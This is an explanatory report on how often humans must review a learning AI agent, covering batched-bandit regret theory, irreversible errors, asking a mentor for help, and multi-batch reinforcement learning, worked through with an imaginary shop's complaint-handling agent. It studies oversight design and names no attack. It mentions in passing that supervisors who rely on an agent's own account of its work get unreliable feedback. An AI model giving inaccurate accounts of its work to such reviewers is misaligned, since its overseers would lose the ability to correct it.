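# Batched and Periodic Human Review Schedules for Learning Agents

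## What a review schedule is and what it can guarantee

A review schedule is the set of times at which a human reviews the work of a learning agent and may change how the agent behaves. Between those times the agent acts without correction. For example, an AI agent that handles complaints for an online shop might make 1,000 decisions a day, such as sending a replacement, paying a refund, offering a voucher or closing an account. Each evening a supervisor reads the day's log and, if something looks wrong, changes the agent's instructions or retrains it before morning.

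The shop is imaginary, but the arrangement is common enough to have its own level on a published scale. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on AI agents in financial institutions, ranks autonomy from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At level 3, "supervised autonomy", a human reads aggregated action logs once a day.

Many experienced users also check an agent's work afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who work with coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and the form of oversight they discussed most was checking the finished output. Twelve of the 17 worked for one large company, and they tended to hand over small tasks, so their wait was shorter than the shop's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent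 autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for a wider group, the users of its coding agent Claude Code. Newcomers let every action through without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

### Terms

A *decision step* is one action by the agent, and T is the total number of steps. If the shop runs its agent for 30 days, T is 30,000. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each situation. A *review* is a scheduled point at which a human judges the agent's accumulated behaviour and the policy may change. The steps between two reviews form a *batch*. M is the number of batches and B is the number of steps in each, so the shop has M = 30 and B = 1,000. Only M − 1 = 29 of its reviews can improve the agent's decisions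 within the month, because the last review comes after the last decision.

A policy that stays the same all day can still treat a broken kettle differently from a lost parcel, but it cannot use what went wrong with the morning's kettles to handle the afternoon's better.

A schedule is *static* if the shop sets all the dates beforehand. It is *adaptive* if each date depends on what earlier reviews showed. For example, a supervisor might come back at noon after a bad evening and skip a day after a good week.

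In the theory of serious mistakes, the supervisor is a *mentor*, someone who can say what they would do in a given situation. A *query* is one situation put to the mentor. The supervisor may answer 200 queries in one evening's review, and an agent can also make a query outside any review, for example by telephoning in the morning. An agent usually makes a query when it meets an *unfamiliar input*, a situation too far from any on which the mentor has already advised.

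*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does over all T steps than a reference policy, which may be the best policy or the mentor's. If the supervisor would have satisfied 27,000 customers in the month by handling every complaint in person, and the agent satisfies 26,400, the regret is 600, or 0.02 per step.

### How many reviews, how much reading, how long a wait

"Daily review" specifies the number of reviews, but not how many decisions the supervisor examines each time or how much time passes before anyone sees a decision. People often confuse these three quantities, but each can change while the others stay the same.

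Suppose the supervisor has time for only 50 of the 1,000 entries and picks them at random. The number of reviews and the wait stay the same, but if ten of the day's decisions were bad, the sample contains at least one of them only about 40% of the time. If a single decision was bad, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find one particular disaster, though it is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it for cases that no automatic check has flagged, to learn how many errors the checks miss.

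Now suppose the supervisor reads all 1,000 entries every evening, but two days late. The supervisor does as many reviews as before, just as thoroughly, but a fault that appears on Monday now goes uncorrected until Wednesday night, and the agent makes 2,000 more decisions with it. Some of those decisions will build on the first mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when an agent keeps working while a human considers an action, the rejection may arrive after other effects already depend on that action.

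If the reviewer reads the log promptly each evening, the shop's first decision of the day waits while the agent makes 999 others, the last waits for none, and the average wait is about 500 steps. Two reviews a day of 500 entries each would halve that average for the same amount of reading. However, more frequent reviews of the log would still come after the agent has acted, and the shop needs an answer before some actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, distinguish models of learning by when the answer arrives. In the standard model, the agent learns the right answer after it has chosen, as with the evening log, whereas in the models that deal with catastrophe, the mentor answers before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes consulting a human only after an irreversible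 act as "notification rather than control".

In practice, an organization would probably combine these schedules. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight at several time scales. Humans review some actions before the agent commits to them, check completed work at the end of each working interval, and more slowly examine patterns across many pieces of work. Each layer has its own frequency, depth of reading and delay.

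### Learning from results that arrive in groups

The simplest mathematical model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each option has an unknown average value, and each try gives one noisy sample of it. The learner loses value whenever it tries an inferior option, but settling on a favourite early risks choosing the wrong one.

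For simplicity, suppose every complaint the shop's agent handles is about a late parcel, and it can offer either a voucher or a refund of the postage. The voucher satisfies 70% of customers and the refund 60%, but nobody knows these rates. With two options, regret equals the gap between their average values times the expected number of uses of the worse one. If the agent uses each option 500 times on the first day, its regret is 0.1 × 500 = 50 satisfied customers. That evening the supervisor sees roughly 350 satisfied customers with vouchers and 300 with refunds, and switches permanently to vouchers. The probability that refunds would look better by chance is below one in a thousand. After the switch, the regret stays at 50 however long the agent runs, and over the month it averages less than 0.002 per decision.

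Holding that review on a different date would have been worse. If it had come after ten days of trials split evenly between the two options, the shop would have lost 500 customers. If it had come after only ten complaints, five for each option, the refund would have been strictly ahead about one time in four, and a shop that then committed to it for the month would have lost about 3,000 customers.

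In the ordinary bandit, the learner sees each result before it makes the next choice. The shop's agent gets its results in the evening, a thousand at a time, which statisticians call *batched* feedback. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions. With batching, the policy can use only the history up to the last review. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*. When M = 1, the learner never acts on anything it has learned, and when M = T, the problem is the ordinary bandit.

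Clinical trials were the main motivation for the model. Doctors treat trial patients in groups, because waiting for each patient's outcome before treating the next is impractical, and they use the results from one group to design the next. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how many groups a trial needs and how large each should be. They found that, for average loss, a handful of groups is often enough.

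The model cannot represent an action that spoils every later step, and this limit matters for the rest of the report. It assumes that the value of an option for each new patient or complaint does not depend on what the learner did before. A terrible choice can therefore do only as much harm as one step allows, and it leaves later steps as promising as they were.

### Low average loss and low total risk

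One kind of guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero as the agent keeps running. In the essay *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano says this is enough when people care very little about any small number of decisions and what matters is behaviour over periods much longer than the time to collect data and retrain. The formal version has a *latency* k, the number of steps between an observation and the first decision that can reflect it, and a bound ρ on how much any one decision can matter. The product ρk is the most damage the agent can do before retraining can correct it. For the shop, k is 1,000, so if one decision can cost at most $50, up to $50,000 is at risk every day.

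Christiano's target is a total loss within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The essay does not work through a daily schedule, but k = 1,000 would represent one with 1,000 steps per trading day. Ignoring the constant, the target is then stricter than the trivial ceiling ρT only once T exceeds k², which is a million steps, or 1,000 days of trading. Theorems for simple bandit problems give much tighter bounds.

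The other kind of guarantee concerns *irreversible errors*, whose damage no later good behaviour can make up for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. For the shop, such an error might be deleting its only customer records. The guarantee should keep the chance of any such error low over the whole run. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff of a step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe on it, given that none has happened yet. The payoffs are multiplied rather than added, which gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. They require the agent's chance to approach the mentor's, and they observe that a guarantee on the average permits any number of mistakes, however severe.

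An agent can meet the average guarantee and fail the other one badly. Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance of an irreversible error on its first day, and the evening reviews make it safer every night, so that the chance on day d is 1/(d + 99) regardless of what happened before. Each such error counts as a loss of one unit, the value of one complaint handled well. The chance of getting through D days without an irreversible error is 99/100 × 100/101 × … × (D + 98)/(D + 99), which simplifies to 99/(D + 99).

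| Days | Average loss per million decisions | Chance of at least one irreversible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 30 | 8.8 | 23% |
| 99 | 7.0 | 50% |
| 891 | 2.6 | 90% |
| 9,801 | 0.5 | 99% |

The average loss heads for zero, and the disaster becomes nearly certain.

A penalty of one unit is too small for losing the customer records, and a penalty that included all the lost business would show the harm in the average as well. But many definitions of regret can't include that lost business, because they compare the agent with the reference policy only in situations the agent has reached. Once the records are gone, no clerk could do much with what remains, so the agent's regret on every later day is zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues avoid this by starting the agent and mentor from the same point and letting each act separately, so that the agent's regret includes the loss of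 the shop the mentor would still have had.

A low total risk requires a very low risk at each step. To have a 99% chance of completing 30,000 steps with no irreversible error, the shop needs an average risk per step of about one in three million. It is not enough for the risk per step to fall in inverse proportion to the length of the run. If each of T steps carries a risk of c/T, the chance of finishing without such an error approaches e^(−c) as T grows, which is about 37% for c = 1. Plaut, Zhu and Russell encounter the same arithmetic in their proof that an agent which rarely asks for help cannot be safe in general.

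Most steps cannot go wrong in this way. Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a piece of software by an agent) and classed 0.8% of the actions as apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate the shop's agent would take eight such actions a day, or 240 a month. If it got each one right with probability 99%, it would have about a 9% chance of getting all 240 right. The figure of eight is rough, because Anthropic's own model did the classifying and a tool call is not quite a decision. Most misjudged emails also do no lasting harm. Still, one supervisor could answer eight questions a day before the agent acts, provided the agent can tell which eight actions to ask about.

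A learning agent cannot safely find out by experiment whether an action causes permanent loss. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries one to find out risks the permanent loss. If it can ask a mentor first, it does not need to experiment, and under suitable assumptions the share of steps on which it asks can fall toward zero.

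Perchet and colleagues' model has review dates but no irreversible errors. The two models by Plaut and co-authors have irreversible errors and a mentor who answers on the same step, so they have no review dates. The shop has all three. Its owner has to decide how often the supervisor should review the agent and what the agent may do between reviews.

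## Theory: how few reviews a learner needs to perform well

If a learner's options stay the same and their average values never change, it performs nearly as well with a few well-timed reviews as it would if it saw every result immediately. Four or five batches are enough for a million steps. However, the first review has to come very early, and this finding fails badly when conditions change.

The benchmark is a learner that sees each result immediately. If results are scaled so that the random noise and the largest possible gap between two options are both about one unit, the learner needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect a gap of Δ, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. The learner soon detects a large gap, and it loses little from a very small one even if it never detects it. The worst gap is about 1/√T, which is just too small to detect in T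 steps. The learner may then use the wrong option for the whole run and lose about T × 1/√T = √T. Over a million steps, that is about 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step. With K options, the worst-case loss grows to about √(KT).

The discovery that a learner can match this with very few updates came from work on a different problem. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, studied a learner that incurs an extra loss whenever it switches options. They proved that if each option's losses come from a fixed distribution, the learner can keep its regret very close to √T while switching only about log log T times. Their algorithm also works in batches and needs only about log log T of them. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is just 4.3 when T is a million and 5.3 when T is a trillion.

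Perchet and colleagues worked out how well a learner with two options can perform for each number of batches, including the two or three that are practical in a clinical trial. Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of options and to schedules that adapt to the results.

### Batched successive elimination

The algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse is simple enough for a supervisor to run with a spreadsheet. In every batch but the last, the learner tries all the surviving options equally often. At the review that follows, it drops any option whose average result trails the best by at least √(γ log(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of times it has tried each survivor and γ sets how cautious it is. In the last batch it uses only the survivor with the best average, because it could no longer use anything it learned from further experiment.

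Suppose the shop plans to handle a million complaints about late parcels and adds a bare apology, which satisfies 30% of customers, to its vouchers and refunds. Set γ to 1, the value Gao and colleagues use in their simulations. On the first day the agent tries each option about 333 times, and the margin for dropping an option is 0.21. Apologies trail vouchers by about 0.4, so the agent drops them. Refunds trail by only about 0.1, so the agent keeps them and divides the second day's complaints between vouchers and refunds. As evidence accumulates, the margin shrinks to 0.106 after the third day and 0.09 after the fourth, so the agent probably drops refunds at the end of one of those days. If it keeps them until the end of the fourth, it will have satisfied about 320 fewer customers than if it had offered only vouchers from the start. The shortfall then stops growing because every later complaint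 gets a voucher.

The margin is wide because a mistaken elimination is permanent. If the agent dropped vouchers after an unlucky day, it would lose reward for the rest of the run. The theorem therefore requires γ to be at least 12, which makes the agent much slower to drop any option but limits the probability of error. The agent drops the best option, or keeps a bad one after seeing enough evidence to drop it, with probability at most about 2/(TK). Even if such an error caused one unit of regret at every step, it would add only a constant to the expected regret.

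Perchet and colleagues use almost the same procedure for two options. The learner tries both equally often until a test at one of the reviews shows that one is clearly better, and then uses that one until the end.

### The schedule for the worst case

The performance of the algorithm depends on the dates of the reviews. With the best dates, Gao and colleagues show that the regret is at most

√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

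apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The table gives the exponent for up to six batches and the resulting figure for a million steps, leaving out those factors and √K.

| Batches (M) | Reviews before the end | Exponent of T | Regret when T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 | 1,600 |
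| 5 | 4 | 16/31 ≈ 0.516 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 5 | 32/63 ≈ 0.508 | 1,100 |
| T (review after every step) | 999,999 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

A single review removes 99% of the worst-case loss, and with four reviews a learner comes within 25% of what it achieves with a review after every step.

The review dates are chosen to balance the worst-case regret across batches. By a review at step t, the algorithm has probably dropped every option that trails the best by more than about 1/√t. Each remaining option adds at most about that much regret per step, so a next batch ending at step t′ adds at most about t′/√t. The first batch has no earlier evidence, so its regret can be as high as one unit per step. Shortening one batch lengthens another, and the total is roughly lowest when every batch has the same worst-case regret, a. That gives the rule t₁ = a, t₂ = a√t₁, t₃ = a√t₂ and so on, with a chosen so that the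 last batch ends at T. This is called the *minimax schedule* because it minimises the maximum regret over all possible gaps.

For T = 1,000,000 and M = 3, the rule gives a = T^(4/7), or about 2,700. The first review comes near step 2,700 and the second near step 139,000. In the first batch, a bad option can lose one unit per step, or about 2,700 in total. After the first review, the remaining options fall short of the best by at most about 0.019 per step, so the loss over 139,000 steps is again at most about 2,700. After the second review, the gap is at most about 0.0027 per step, which also adds up to about 2,700 over a million steps.

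At 1,000 complaints a day, the supervisor would review the agent on day 3 and day 139, and not again in the remaining 861 days. The first review must come so soon because it is the only protection against an option that is much worse than the others. If the shop skipped the first review and kept the second, it could lose on the order of 139,000 units to such an option, which no later review could recover. The second review is for detecting differences of less than 2%, which take far longer to detect and do far less harm in the meantime.

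The log log T growth in the number of batches needed follows from the same formula. With M batches, the exponent of T in the regret exceeds one half by 1/(2^(M+1) − 2), so each extra batch roughly halves the excess. Squaring the length of the run doubles log T, and one extra batch is enough to compensate. Four batches bring the regret of a million-step run to within a factor of 1.6 of √T, and five are enough for a trillion steps.

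Perchet and colleagues give the example of a medical study that measures infections six months after treatment. With minimax batches, the study would take a year and a half. An earlier bandit algorithm that also works in batches, but was not designed to use few of them, could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

### The schedule for options that clearly differ

The √T rate applies to the worst possible gap between the options. When the options differ clearly, the regret of a learner with immediate feedback grows only in proportion to log T divided by the gap. A learner with batched feedback needs more reviews to match that rate, about log T.

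The suitable dates form a *geometric schedule*, in which each review comes at a fixed multiple of the time of the one before. With M batches, the multiple is b = T^(1/M). If the evidence at one review is slightly too weak to drop an option, the learner must keep using it until the next, by which time it will have run b times as long as necessary. Gao and colleagues therefore bound the regret by about K · T^(1/M) divided by the smallest gap. For a million steps and three batches, b is 100 and the reviews come at steps 100 and 10,000, so the learner may keep a bad option 100 times too long. With 20 batches, b falls to 2.

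The learner does not know the gap beforehand. To keep its regret within a constant factor of the best possible for every gap, it needs a review soon after the evidence becomes sufficient, whether that happens at step 100 or step 100,000. The review times must therefore grow by a constant ratio from 1 to T, which takes about log T reviews. The minimax schedule spaces its reviews further apart. Between its reviews at steps 2,700 and 139,000, a learner could use an inferior option about 50 times longer than necessary, though its total loss would still be within the worst-case bound.

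### What equal spacing costs

Organizations usually review at equal intervals. Perchet and colleagues considered this case for two options and showed that equal spacing adds a term of order TΔ/M to the regret bound. A lower bound for any number of options follows from a lemma by Gao and colleagues. For any static schedule t₁, t₂, …, t_M and any smallest gap Δ up to √K, some set of options forces a regret of at least

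Δ · Σ (t_j − t_(j−1))/4 · exp(−2 t_(j−1) Δ²/(K − 1)),

where the sum runs over the batches j = 1 to M and t₀ = 0. Each term is the length of a batch multiplied by a factor for how little the learner can know when the batch begins. Nothing is known before the first batch, so its exponential factor is 1. All the terms are positive, so the first alone is a valid lower bound. With equal batches and Δ = 1, it is T/(4M).

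The comparison with the minimax schedule is derived here from this lemma and does not appear in the paper. The three unequal batches have a worst-case regret of about 2,700. With constants dropped, equal batches can match that only if T/M is at most 2,700, which requires about 370 batches. They need that many because the first review must come as early as it does in the unequal schedule. The other 368 reviews do little to reduce worst-case regret. The true number of equal batches could be well below 370, because the bound for the unequal schedule leaves out constants and logarithms, but it still grows in proportion to T^(3/7), while the unequal schedule needs only two reviews for any T.

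Equal spacing is much less wasteful when the batches are short compared with the run. With batches of B steps, M = T/B, and Perchet and colleagues' extra term TΔ/M becomes BΔ. This is at most B, so the total is at most of order √T + B, and batches of up to about √T steps keep the usual √T rate. This too is a derivation, but a short one from a published theorem. For a larger number of options, K, *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) gives a bound of √(KT) + K·B, based on earlier work on delayed feedback, which keeps the usual rate for batches of up to about √(T/K) steps.

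The shop's batches are 1,000 steps long, which is √T for a run of 1,000 days. Daily review therefore at most roughly doubles a worst-case loss of about 1,000, to 2,000, or 0.2% of the decisions. The daily wait adds so little loss because it matters only once, on the day when the evidence against refunds becomes sufficient. As in the earlier example with two options, the wait means at most 50 fewer satisfied customers, however long the run.

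For a 30-day run, √T is 173, so a batch of 1,000 is far too long by this standard. A learner reviewed in batches of that size could lose more on the first day than a learner with immediate feedback would lose in the month.

### Lower bounds and adaptive dates

Gao and colleagues prove that, for static schedules, no algorithm can do much better than theirs with the same number of reviews. The minimum regret has the same exponents as their algorithm's regret, both in the worst case and when the options clearly differ. To prove this, they use the balancing argument in reverse. They choose a gap between the options that is slightly too small to detect by the start of a batch, so any learner risks spending the whole batch on the wrong option.

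Adaptive schedules have the same exponents as schedules fixed in advance. With three batches and a million steps, the proof uses two milestones, again at about 2,700 and 139,000. On any schedule, at least one of three things must happen: the first batch runs past 2,700, the second begins before 2,700 and runs past 139,000, or the last begins before 139,000. In each case the learner commits to a long stretch on too little evidence. It can't use its earlier results to avoid this, because they look much the same whether or not a slightly better option exists. The lower bound for adaptive schedules is weaker by a factor of M², and the paper leaves open whether that factor can be removed. Since the useful number of batches is at most about log T, the factor is small compared with any power of T.

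The same conclusion holds when the options form a continuous range. For example, the shop might offer a voucher for any amount up to $20, with similar amounts pleasing similar shares of customers. Feng, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback*, give an algorithm that divides the range into equal intervals, tries each one equally often, drops the poor ones at the review and subdivides the rest. They prove that about log log T batches are enough to reach the best possible rate and that no algorithm can reach it with fewer.

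Adaptive batches can also improve the regret bound for options that clearly differ. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* uses them to replace K divided by the smallest gap with the sum of 1/gap over the inferior options. If one of 100 options trails the best by 0.01 and 98 others trail by 1, this quantity falls from 10,000 to 198.

Adaptive dates can also save reviews when the problem is easy. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, adapt a 1933 method in which the learner picks each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. They divide the run into cycles, each lasting until the learner has used two different options. A review falls due when the number of cycles in which some option has appeared reaches a fixed multiple of its value at the last review. Once one option is clearly ahead, the learner seldom picks another, so the cycles lengthen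 and the reviews spread out. For two options, a million steps and a multiple of 2, their theorem allows at most 40 batches. The average number for a given problem grows only as K log log T. The regret stays close to that of a learner with immediate feedback. The method doesn't require knowing T in advance, whereas the minimax schedule needs T to set even its first date. However, a human supervisor can't predict when the reviews will fall due.

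Review dates often depend on when a supervisor is free, so neither the learner nor its designer chooses them. For fixed distributions, Qiao and Wu measure the difficulty of an imposed schedule by the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of steps before it. If no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, the learner achieves the usual rates, up to logarithmic factors. They treat the first batch as if one step came before it, so it must also be short.

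The shop could apply the same principle by holding its first review after one full day and another each time the total running time doubles. The supervisor would read the log on the evenings of days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to day 512, which makes ten reviews in 1,000 days. If a review doesn't eliminate the worse of two options, that option's number of trials can at most double by the next review. An elimination argument then limits the regret to at most about twice the bound for review after every step, or to the first day's loss if that is larger.

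### Few reviews need a good memory

All these algorithms keep an exact record of each option from one review to the next. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner that can keep only W bits needs at least on the order of K/W batches to stay near the √(KT) rate, even if it chooses the review dates adaptively. Either limit alone does little harm, since a learner with immediate feedback needs only about log T bits, and a learner with unlimited memory needs only about log log T batches. But when a batched learner has only log T bits of memory, the number of batches must grow almost in proportion to the number of options.

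To prove the lower bound, Huang and colleagues construct problems in which half the options are good, and show that a learner with near-optimal regret must gather on the order of K bits about which ones are good. This information can affect later batches only through the W bits the learner keeps at each review. M reviews therefore carry at most about MW bits, so M must be at least about K/W. An algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors keeps the record of the best option found so far, compares it with a small group of challengers, and then discards the challengers' records to make room for the next group.

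Computer storage is cheap, and a shop with 1,000 possible replies can store exact totals for all of them. The theorem matters more when little information is kept after a review. If a supervisor reads a day's log, writes the agent a two-line instruction and discards the rest, the agent begins the next day with very little memory of its experiments. This is only an analogy, because the theorem limits the memory of the whole learning system, and the supervisor also remembers things.

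### When conditions change

The bounds for few reviews assume that each option's average reward stays the same throughout. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* gives an example of the loss when this assumption fails. Two options give no reward at first. From a random step until the end, one of them gives a reward of one each time it is chosen. The learner can't find out until the next review, which is on average half a batch away. Until then, it can't tell which option has improved and loses half of the available reward, so its expected loss is a quarter of the length of the batch in which the change falls.

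Long batches are also more likely to contain the change. Averaged over all possible moments, the regret is at least the sum of the squared batch lengths divided by 4T. Entering the two schedules for a million steps into this formula gives figures that do not appear in the paper:

| Schedule | Reviews before the end | Regret if averages never change (constants and logarithms dropped) | Regret after one change, at least |
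|---|---|---|---|
| Three minimax batches | 2 | 2,700 | 190,000 |
| Three equal batches | 2 | 333,000 | 83,000 |
| Daily review | 999 | 2,000 | 250 |

The minimax schedule does badly because its last batch takes up 86% of the run. For a given number of batches, equal lengths give the smallest sum of squares, and the bound is then T/(4M). Choosing the review dates adaptively cannot improve on this bound, because observations before the change give no information about when it will come. When conditions may change, equal spacing is therefore better than the minimax schedule, and the number of reviews matters far more. If the shop's conditions changed this drastically once a month, a learner reviewed daily would lose about 250 units each time, or some 8,000 in 1,000 days.

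Theorists also study the extreme case, in which an adversary may change the value of every option at every step and the learner competes with the best single option in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the regret when distributions are fixed but multiplies it in adversarial problems. Delay multiplies the regret because their method for the adversarial case rotates through copies of the learner. If each answer takes 999 steps to arrive, they run 1,000 copies, so that each has its answer before its next turn. Each copy learns separately from only a thousandth of the run, so a regret of √T for one learner becomes 1,000 × √(T/1,000), about 32 times as large.

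For batched review, Qiao and Wu show that the best achievable adversarial regret grows with the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. Over a million steps, that quantity is about 32,000 under daily review and about 870,000 with the three minimax batches, which is close to the maximum of one million. A learner can achieve the best rate without knowing the review dates in advance, and knowing them would improve it by at most a logarithmic factor.

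Even the original log log T result depends on fixed distributions. In the same paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when losses drift and each switch between options adds a penalty, regret rises to about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps. In their example, the losses of two options drift up and down together, with one always slightly lower. A learner that stays with one option observes only the drift, so it has to keep switching to find out which option is better.

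Most workplaces probably lie between these extremes, with conditions that change but not at every step. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* lists the batched version of that problem as future work. Li and Li (2025) solve a related problem in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. Their learner can see the results of only Q of its T steps, while the average values drift by a total of at most V over the run. They prove that the best possible regret is about (KV)^(1/3) · T/Q^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and their algorithm achieves it without knowing V. If the shop's supervisor reads 50 of the 1,000 entries each day, Q is a twentieth of T, and the regret is about 2.7 times what it would be if the supervisor read every entry.

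The learner in this model receives each result as soon as it requests it, so the theorem concerns the number of reviews, not the delay in getting them. The algorithm must still choose when to query, and it can't leave long gaps because an option may get worse between queries. Li and Li's algorithm therefore spreads its queries almost evenly over the run. It also starts new rounds of testing at random times, some short enough to detect sudden changes and others long enough to detect slow ones.

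### What else human review may break

The theorems also assume that the learner receives no feedback within a batch. The shop's agent may see a customer's angry reply within minutes and can adjust the rest of that conversation, so the theory may be too pessimistic about the hours between reviews. It is more likely to be too optimistic about the review itself, because the standard model gives the learner the result of every step, with noise but without bias. A supervisor who reads only a sample, misjudges some cases, or relies on the agent's own account of its work provides less complete or less reliable feedback. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends batched learning to feedback that an adversary has partly corrupted, which its authors believe nobody had studied before.

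Elimination also depends on deliberate experimentation. In the three-batch schedule, the agent divides its customers evenly among the surviving options for more than 136,000 decisions after the first review, even though one option already looks better, and few shops would agree to that. A supervisor who only corrects visible mistakes will stop the agent from repeating what has failed, but may never discover a better option that the agent has not tried. The guarantees do not cover that kind of review, however often it takes place.

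Finally, the theorems use the bandit model, which assumes that every loss is bounded and leaves later steps unchanged. This is seldom true of an agent working through a long task. With three options and a first review at step 2,700, batched successive elimination tries each option about 900 times before that review. If one option can delete the shop's customer records, it may take only one of those trials to lose them.

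## Theory: why longer tasks need more reviews

In a bandit problem, a learner can try every option in the first batch, because no choice affects which options are available next. In a task with many steps, each action helps determine which situation comes next. An agent that always goes wrong at step 3 never sees step 4, so it can't learn what to do there until it learns to get past step 3, and each such advance has to wait for a review. In the worst case, the number of reviews therefore grows with the length of the task, whereas a bandit learner needs only four or five batches for a million steps.

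The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. It has S states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and A actions. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Each task lasts H steps, and the agent then starts a new one from the same initial state, so N tasks take T = NH steps. Researchers often assume that the agent knows from the start what every outcome is worth and only has to learn which actions lead where.

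Treating every possible policy as an option in one bandit problem would make about log log T batches enough, but the regret would grow with the square root of the number of policies, as Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*. They count A^(SH) deterministic policies for S states, A actions and H steps. With two states, ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10^40.

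### A chain of 20 steps

Suppose the shop's agent also claims compensation from couriers for lost parcels. A claim takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent chooses from ten actions, only one of which continues the claim rather than ending it. The shop receives money only if the agent completes all 20 steps. The agent handles 1,000 claims a day and doesn't know at the start which actions are right.

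On the first day, the agent can try each of the 10 × 10 × 10 combinations of actions for the first three steps once. One claim gets past step 3, and the evening's log records which actions took it there. The log contains almost nothing about later steps, because that claim has a one in ten chance of getting past step 4. On the second day, the agent repeats the three actions it now knows and tries every combination for the next three steps. Without lucky guesses, it knows 18 steps after six reviews, finds the last two on day 7, and completes every claim from day 8.

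Extra reviews help the agent far more than extra claims. With 10,000 claims a day, the agent would learn four steps per review instead of three and would still need five days. It would need 10^20 claims to learn the whole route in one day. If it saw the result of each claim before starting the next, it would need an average of 4.5 failures to find each right action, or 90 failed claims in all. Under daily review, nearly 7,000 claims fail. The agent waited a day for results only once when it was choosing between vouchers and refunds, but here it has to wait again at every stage.

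Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, use chains like this one to prove a general lower bound. To keep its regret near the usual √T rate, a learner needs at least on the order of

H/log_A T + log log T

batches. The quantity log_A T is roughly the number of steps that T trials can reveal when each step has A possible actions, just as 1,000 claims revealed log₁₀ 1,000 = 3 steps. The second term comes from the bandit theorems, since a bandit is a task with a single step. (The paper counts tasks where this formula counts steps, which makes little difference inside a logarithm.)

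The proof joins blocks of about 2 log_A N steps. Each block is so long that a policy chosen without information about it will almost certainly fail in all N attempts. The learner therefore needs a new policy for nearly every block, even if it chooses its review dates adaptively. For 30,000 tasks of 1,000 steps with ten actions, the blocks are ten steps long and the learner needs at least 49 batches. For tasks of 20 steps, the constants in the proof are too loose to give a useful number, but the direct calculation above gives seven days.

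In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe this obstacle as an "information boundary" that each batch can push forward by only a few steps. Their example is medical treatment in stages. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, leaving too few to show what works in the next stage. The obstacle also exists in tasks whose rules never change, such as the video game Breakout, where a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

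The boundary moves faster if the agent can start some tasks in the middle or begins with some skill. If the shop's agent already picked the right action 90% of the time at every step, about 12% of its claims would get through all 20 steps, and the first evening's log would cover the whole route. This calculation is not in the papers, but it suggests that the bound matters less for an agent with experience of similar work than for a complete beginner. The advantage disappears if the agent is reliably wrong at one step, because every claim then stops there. A supervisor who knows the courier's procedure could also avoid the bound by writing down all 20 steps, because the theorem covers only learning from results.

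### Batches, policy changes and deployments

Researchers have three ways to measure how often a learner changes its policy, and for long tasks the results can differ by a factor of hundreds. In the table, a *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, while a *randomised* policy may take different actions.

| Measure | What it counts | Supervisor it suits | Approximate number needed |
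|---|---|---|---|
| Batches | Periods between review dates set in advance | One who keeps a calendar | At least H/log_A T + log log T; H + log log T is enough |
| Policy changes (*switching cost*) | Every replacement of one policy by another | One who approves each new policy | HSA log log T with deterministic policies |
| Deployments (*deployment complexity*) | Batches of similar size before the learner can deliver a good policy | One who holds regular reviews during a trial period | H with randomised policies; dH with deterministic ones |

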